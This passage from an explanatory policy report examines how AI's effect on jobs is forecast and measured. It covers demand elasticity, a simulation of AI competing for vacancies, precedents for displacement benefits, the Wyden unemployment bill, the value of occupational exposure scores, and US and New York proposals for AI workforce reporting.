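Even forecasters who agree about adoption can disagree about jobs, because lower costs may bring in more customers. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. In a simple case, AI makes each worker 15 percent more productive and companies pass the whole saving on to customers. If ε is the elasticity, the number of workers changes by a factor of:

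1.15^(ε − 1)

With an elasticity of 0.5, an occupation with 1 million workers would lose about 67,000 jobs. With an elasticity of 1, the additional sales would exactly offset the higher productivity, and employment would stay the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, the occupation would gain about 72,000 jobs, even though the technology and level of adoption are the same in all three cases. Goldman Sachs compares this effect to the Jevons paradox, the finding from the 1800s that using coal more efficiently led people to burn more of it.

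AI may also do whole jobs instead of making workers more productive, and then people can lose work even when sales grow quickly. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates this with 300 human job seekers and 25 firms. AI systems apply for the same positions as the humans and cost 70 percent as much. Firms can add positions when demand makes it worthwhile, hire the cheapest adequate applicant, and replace a human with AI when the saving covers the cost of dismissal.

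| Elasticity of demand | Rise in unemployment | Share of jobs that AI holds at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 points | 36% |
| 2 | 4.1 points | 35% |
| 4 | 0.7 points | 32% |
| 8 | 0.3 points (not significant) | 32% |

AI ends up doing about a third of the work in every row, but unemployment rises about ten times as much with an elasticity of 1.5 as with an elasticity of 4. When Fofanah stopped firms from changing their number of positions, unemployment rose by 23.7 points. A forecaster who assumes a fixed amount of work will therefore predict far larger losses than one who expects companies to grow.

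In the simulation, a count of layoffs would have missed AI's effect on employment when AI cost as much as a human. Firms dismissed nobody because of AI, yet unemployment rose by 9.2 points, more than when AI was cheap. AI systems took openings that people would otherwise have filled, and firms expanded less because AI saved them no money.

That result depends on AI systems constantly competing for vacancies, even when they offer no saving. A real company would have little reason to install a system that costs as much as an employee and does the same work. Fofanah also kept wages fixed and says the results show a mechanism and "put no numbers on real markets". The simulation doesn't show whether 4.1 points is more realistic than 0.7, but it does show that two forecasters could agree completely on what AI can do and how many employers will use it and still disagree tenfold about unemployment.

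## Which measures can support policy or forecasting

How useful a measure is depends on the decision it has to support. Officials who have to act before forecasters agree may not need to know how many jobs AI has eliminated. To pay ordinary unemployment benefits, a state mainly needs to know that a person was laid off. A college planning a retraining course needs to know which jobs are likely to shrink, but not how many will be lost nationally.

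| Use | What must be known | How soon | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying benefits to displaced workers | Whether a person lost a job, and perhaps why | Within weeks | Someone goes without income, or gets money meant for others |
| Triggering wider aid | Whether unusually many people are out of work | Within a few months | Help arrives late, or when few people need it |
| Choosing whom to retrain | Which jobs are likely to shrink | A year or more ahead | People train to leave safe jobs, or stay in shrinking ones |
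| Forecasting employment | How many jobs there will be on a given date | Before that date | Governments and students plan for the wrong number |

### Proving the cause case by case

If the government paid extra benefits to people who lost their jobs to AI, someone would have to decide which job losses AI had caused. The closest US precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that began in 1962 for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. It offered retraining and more weeks of income support than ordinary unemployment insurance.

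Workers, their union or their employer petitioned the Labor Department on behalf of everyone affected at a workplace. Investigators then questioned the employer, and often its customers, to decide whether imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs or whether the company had moved the work abroad. The law gave them 40 days, but many decisions took far longer when petitions surged around 2009.

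The department also made mistakes. For years it turned down software workers because it didn't consider software an "article" unless it came on a physical medium such as a disk. It changed that policy in 2006, after workers challenged it in court. The US Court of International Trade also sent back denials in which investigators had accepted employers' answers without checking them, and the department then approved some of the workers it had rejected. The department stopped certifying new groups in July 2022, when the program's authorization lapsed.

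Job losses from AI would be harder to investigate than job losses from imports. Investigators can ask a factory's customers whether they now buy from a foreign supplier, but no one outside an insurer can tell as easily whether it would have kept a claims clerk without AI.

Even careful investigators would wrongly approve many people, because AI seems to account for so few layoffs. Suppose 100,000 people lose their jobs, 1,000 of them because of AI, and all 100,000 apply for the extra benefit. If investigators are right 90 percent of the time, they approve 900 of the 1,000, but they also approve 9,900 of the other 99,000. Only about 8 percent of the people they approve lost their jobs to AI, and 100 people who did are denied the benefit.

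Employers' statements would be quicker to use but easy to manipulate. If the government pays the benefits, a company can blame AI to help the people it lays off qualify. A company worried about its reputation can deny that AI was involved. If benefits had depended on New York's layoff notices, nobody laid off by the 160 companies that filed them would have qualified.

The government could help people who lose their jobs without determining whether AI was the cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason". Covering every layoff would cost more than covering only those caused by AI, but a clerk who loses a job in a merger has the same rent to pay as one replaced by AI.

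### Longer benefits when unemployment is high

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and three other Democrats introduced a bill on October 23, 2026 that mostly takes this approach. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that an unemployment rate of 8.5 percent would let people collect benefits for 52 weeks, twice the usual limit of 26. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would also require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of regular benefits by 2028.

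If longer unemployment benefits were tied to the unemployment rate, they wouldn't depend on any finding about AI. The rate is published every month, and employers' announcements can't change it. A call center worker whose employer lost a client to a chatbot would get the same help as one whose own employer installed the chatbot.

But unemployment was only 4.0 percent in November. To reach 8.5 percent, about 7.7 million more people would have to be out of work. The table shows roughly how high each of the forecasts discussed earlier would push the rate from its November level if nothing else changed. For the finance chiefs and Acemoglu, each net job loss is assumed to add one unemployed person.

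| Forecast | Unemployment rate | 52 weeks of benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| Finance chiefs: 502,000 fewer jobs in a year | 4.3% | No |
| Goldman Sachs: 15 million displaced over ten years | Less than 5% | No |
| Acemoglu: less than 2 to 4% of jobs lost within five years | Up to 7.7% | No |
| Projections cited by Senator Hawley | 10 to 20% | Yes |

So AI could displace 15 million people without triggering 52 weeks of benefits if most of them found new jobs fairly quickly. This design is reasonable because people need longer benefits most when work is hard to find. If Goldman is right that companies tend to automate in recessions, the longer benefits would also be available when many of the losses occurred.

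The trigger would miss a collapse in one occupation, though. Half of all paralegals could lose their jobs while the national unemployment rate barely moved. The trigger would also miss people who gave up looking for work, since they no longer count as unemployed.

Another part of the bill does seem to depend on why someone lost their job. The Transition Wages program would support people displaced by technological change for up to 26 additional weeks while they learn new skills. Deciding who qualifies would involve the same difficulties as in Trade Adjustment Assistance. The bill would also create a "jobseeker's allowance" for people outside regular unemployment insurance, such as gig workers. If the allowance covered graduates who had never had a job, it could help the group that payroll records suggest is losing out.

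Blake notes that the bill would have to get through a Republican-controlled Finance Committee. The bill will also expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless lawmakers pass it first. If it expires, Wyden could reintroduce it.

### Do exposure scores predict which jobs shrink?

Retraining takes months or years, so a program that waits for layoffs will start late. Exposure scores are available before layoffs happen, and an agency that can train only some people mainly needs to know which occupations to put first. But the scores are useful for this only if the occupations with the highest scores tend to lose jobs.

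Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, tested this with a score designed for AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps without a person stepping in. For each task in an occupation, they multiply the task's importance by how well AI can do it, how much of it AI can finish without human help, and how far employers in the region have adopted agents. They then add up the results to get the occupation's score.

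One study scored 236 occupations in finance, law, health care, sales and office work in five US metropolitan areas, then compared the scores with changes in employment from May 2023 to May 2024. Across 296 pairs of occupation and area, the correlation was −0.04, which could easily be due to chance. The correlation would be −1 if the highest-scoring occupations always did worst, and about 0 if the scores contained no information.

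There were some hints of an effect. Occupations with above-average scores grew by 2.0 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for the others. Sales occupations had a statistically significant correlation of −0.40. But sales is one of six occupational groups, and if Gupta and Kumar checked all six, they would have had about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one result that strong by luck alone.

Gupta and Kumar suggest that they tested too early, before AI agents had spread far enough to affect employment. Their own adoption formula gives this explanation little support. For the San Francisco Bay Area, it implies that adoption rose from about 30 to 48 percent during the year they tested, and to about 66 percent the year after. If an 18-point increase had no visible effect in the first year, it isn't clear why another 18 points should have one in the second.

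They also cite figures showing that, in the second quarter of 2025, employment was down 0.6 percent from a year earlier in the high-scoring industries (finance, law and business support) and up 3.6 percent in health care. Because health care is the only low-scoring industry in the comparison, the gap could simply reflect an aging population's need for care.

Gupta and Kumar predicted that the correlation would be stronger than −0.15 in the May 2025 data, which were due in May 2026, and promised to publish the result either way. This is a fair test of whether the scores contain any information. But a correlation of −0.15 would explain only about 2 percent of the variation in the rankings (0.15² ≈ 0.02), so an agency that relied on the scores would choose occupations only slightly better than at random.

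The number of occupations at risk also depends heavily on how fast employers adopt AI. In the Bay Area, 2.5 percent of occupations pass Gupta and Kumar's threshold for moderate risk by 2027 if adoption is slow, and 87.3 percent if it is fast. Workers can't easily manipulate the risk scores, but an agency that wanted a larger or smaller training budget could change the result greatly by choosing the adoption speed.

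Older scores don't have a much better record. The 2013 scores added no reliable information once economists accounted for whether work was routine. Combining several measures seems to help, as Frank and colleagues found for unemployment risk. Before spending much money, an agency could use several scores to list occupations and then check whether local employers are hiring fewer people in them.

### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

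No one has yet published a comparison of any of the main forecasts of jobs lost to AI with what happened. Goldman's forecast of 15 million displaced workers runs until about 2036. The finance chiefs' forecast for 2026 has only just come due, and Frey and Osborne set no date for their 47 percent.

Some forecasts will be hard to score even after their target dates pass. Official statistics can show how many jobs there were in 2026, but not whether there would have been 502,000 more without AI. A forecast of something official statistics record, such as the number of customer service representatives in May 2028, would be much easier to check.

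Comparing each forecast with a simple alternative would also help. Suppose employment in an occupation has been falling by 3 percent a year. A forecaster expects AI to increase the decline to 10 percent next year, and the actual decline is 4 percent. The forecaster was right that the decline would speed up but was off by six percentage points. Someone who ignored AI and assumed the old trend would continue would have been off by only one.

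Forecasters also need to know how quickly AI is spreading, and some published indicators can mislead them. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) examines an index that compares growth in the hiring of people with AI skills to growth in all hiring. The index comes from OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy site.

Suppose companies hire 1,000 people with AI skills in each of two years, while total hiring falls from 100,000 to 80,000. The share of hires with AI skills rises from 1 to 1.25 percent, even though their number hasn't changed. Since a fall in hiring also tends to reduce employment, an index based on this share can rise as employment falls, even if AI has replaced nobody.

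A regression of employment growth on the index therefore combines three influences:

estimate = business cycle + AI displacement + other shared shocks

The data give only the total, so the same estimate could fit any amount of displacement, including none. Bertamini and colleagues show that publishing the number of hires alongside the ratio would remove the first term but not the third.

They then ran such a regression for 24 European countries from 2019 to 2024. An increase of one standard deviation in the index went with employment growth about 0.47 percentage points lower. But a few countries supplied most of the information, and the data could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.9 to 2.1 points. In newer data, the relationship disappeared when they left out 2021, the year a redesign of the EU's labor survey disrupted the figures.

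The index itself was unstable. Two versions obtained at different times differed in at least 81 of 208 cases on whether AI hiring was growing faster or slower than hiring overall. Bertamini and colleagues didn't test the exposure scores used in US studies, but their results are still a good reason for forecasters to save the exact data they use and report the smallest effect they could detect.

### Proposals for better data

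Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several ways to get better figures on AI and jobs.

| Source | What it would measure | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Congress) | Layoffs, hires and unfilled jobs that large employers attribute to AI, every quarter | Most small companies, and effects that employers don't recognize |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (Congress) | AI use at work, the occupations most affected, and AI's role in mass layoffs | Companies that don't volunteer data, and small layoffs |
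| AI Labor Information Act (New York) | Employers' yearly estimates of people displaced, people hired and jobs left empty | Most small companies, and how much of each loss was due to AI |
| Census Bureau's business survey (already running) | How many businesses use AI, and whether it raises or lowers their employment | How many jobs, and which ones |
| Linked survey, payroll and tax records | Hiring, departures and pay at companies that use AI, compared with others | Jobs lost at competitors and suppliers |

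Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to send the Labor Department quarterly reports that include layoffs substantially due to AI. The department could extend the rule to large private companies.

The PREPARE Act relies more on surveys and on data that companies volunteer. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat John Hickenlooper, want to add questions about AI to federal surveys and track how workers move between affected jobs. Companies that volunteer data may differ from those that don't, for example because AI has helped them grow. The bill would also require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. The PREPARE Act, the Clarity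 Act and the Wyden bill will all expire in January unless Congress passes them.

At a Senate hearing on the PREPARE Act in July 2026, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked Congress to set standard definitions. These are needed because the same layoffs can produce different counts. If a company laid off 60 people mainly because of weak sales, with AI playing a small part, it would report all 60 under New York's proposed law, which counts people displaced "in full or in part" because of AI, but probably none under the Clarity Act.

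### New York's proposed annual reports

The New York State Senate's bill *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), also called the AI Labor Information Act, would produce the most complete set of figures. It covers publicly traded companies and those with more than 50 employees that do business in the state. The invented firm with 1,000 employees would report 20 people displaced, 30 posts left empty and 15 people hired, which is enough to calculate its net loss of 35.

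The bill's wording would make real reports harder to interpret. Employers would give one combined figure for people who lost their jobs and people whose hours fell, so a company that cut 100 people's hours by one a week would report the same number as a company that laid off 100 people. The bill also doesn't limit the estimates to jobs in New York, so a national bank might count workers across the country unless the state's labor department designed the forms to rule this out.

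The figures would arrive too slowly to help someone who had just lost a job. Employers would report by March 1 on the previous calendar year, and the department would then have 120 days to publish the results. A job lost in January 2027 might not appear until late June 2028. That could still be soon enough for planning courses, one of the sponsors' intended uses according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

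Employers object most strongly to having to identify the cause. The Business Council of New York State, which has more than 3,200 members, calls separating AI from other influences "statistically speculative and operationally impossible" in its memo *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*. It also warns that the reports could expose trade secrets, that the labor department could add new requirements whenever it liked, and that Congress may soon override state rules on AI.

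The objection about causes is serious, but "impossible" goes too far, because hundreds of finance chiefs gave estimates of this kind in a survey. They chose from broad ranges and could say they were unsure, and New York could allow the same kinds of answers.

The risk to trade secrets seems smaller, because the department would publish only combined figures by industry, region and company size. Competitors might still work out the numbers for a company that dominated its local industry, but the department could prevent this by withholding figures that cover only a few employers.

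State Senator George Borrello proposed a survey instead of mandatory reporting. According to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026), he asked whether using ChatGPT to make an ad instead of hiring someone would count as an effect on jobs. He also objected to fining companies up to $500 a day for not reporting, though the state would have to waive or reduce the fine if a company fixed the problem within 90 days. A confidential survey might get franker answers, but many companies would ignore it; only about a quarter of the finance chiefs' panel responded to its survey.

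The bill passed the Senate by 38 votes to 22 and the Assembly by 105 to 35 in June 2026. In September, lawmakers were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026), and there has been no word of a signature or veto since. In November, she vetoed a separate bill that would have required generative AI systems to warn users about inaccurate answers (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). She also signed at least five other bills after lawmakers agreed to amend them next year. A similar deal could fix this bill's wording on hours and on jobs outside New York.

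### Linking AI use to hiring

The Census Bureau's survey would be far more useful if researchers could see what happened to the workforce of each company that reports using AI.

At the July hearing, Liya Palagashvili of Mercatus, a think tank at George Mason University, proposed linking businesses' survey answers to data on their hiring and wages. The government could match each company's answers to the wage records that employers already file for unemployment insurance. Researchers could then track hiring, departures and pay before and after a company began using AI, and compare them with those at similar companies that didn't use it. Employers would not have to say why any job disappeared, so they would have less opportunity to exaggerate or conceal AI's role. Humlum and Vestergaard have already done much the same in Denmark.

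US wage records generally don't include a worker's occupation, and Palagashvili wants employers to add it. This would reveal shifts between occupations, which the payroll survey can't show. But employers would have to classify every worker and keep the classifications up to date.

Palagashvili also asked for a faster measure of new one-person businesses. Tax returns could show a fall in a freelance illustrator's income, but only after the year ends. Neither the Clarity Act nor New York's bill is likely to count such lost work.

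Linked records wouldn't prove what AI caused, because companies that adopt it may differ in other ways from companies that don't, and may take business from them. Comparing the two groups also requires enough similar companies that don't use AI. About 25 percent of workplaces use it, so there are still plenty that don't, but there will be fewer each year.
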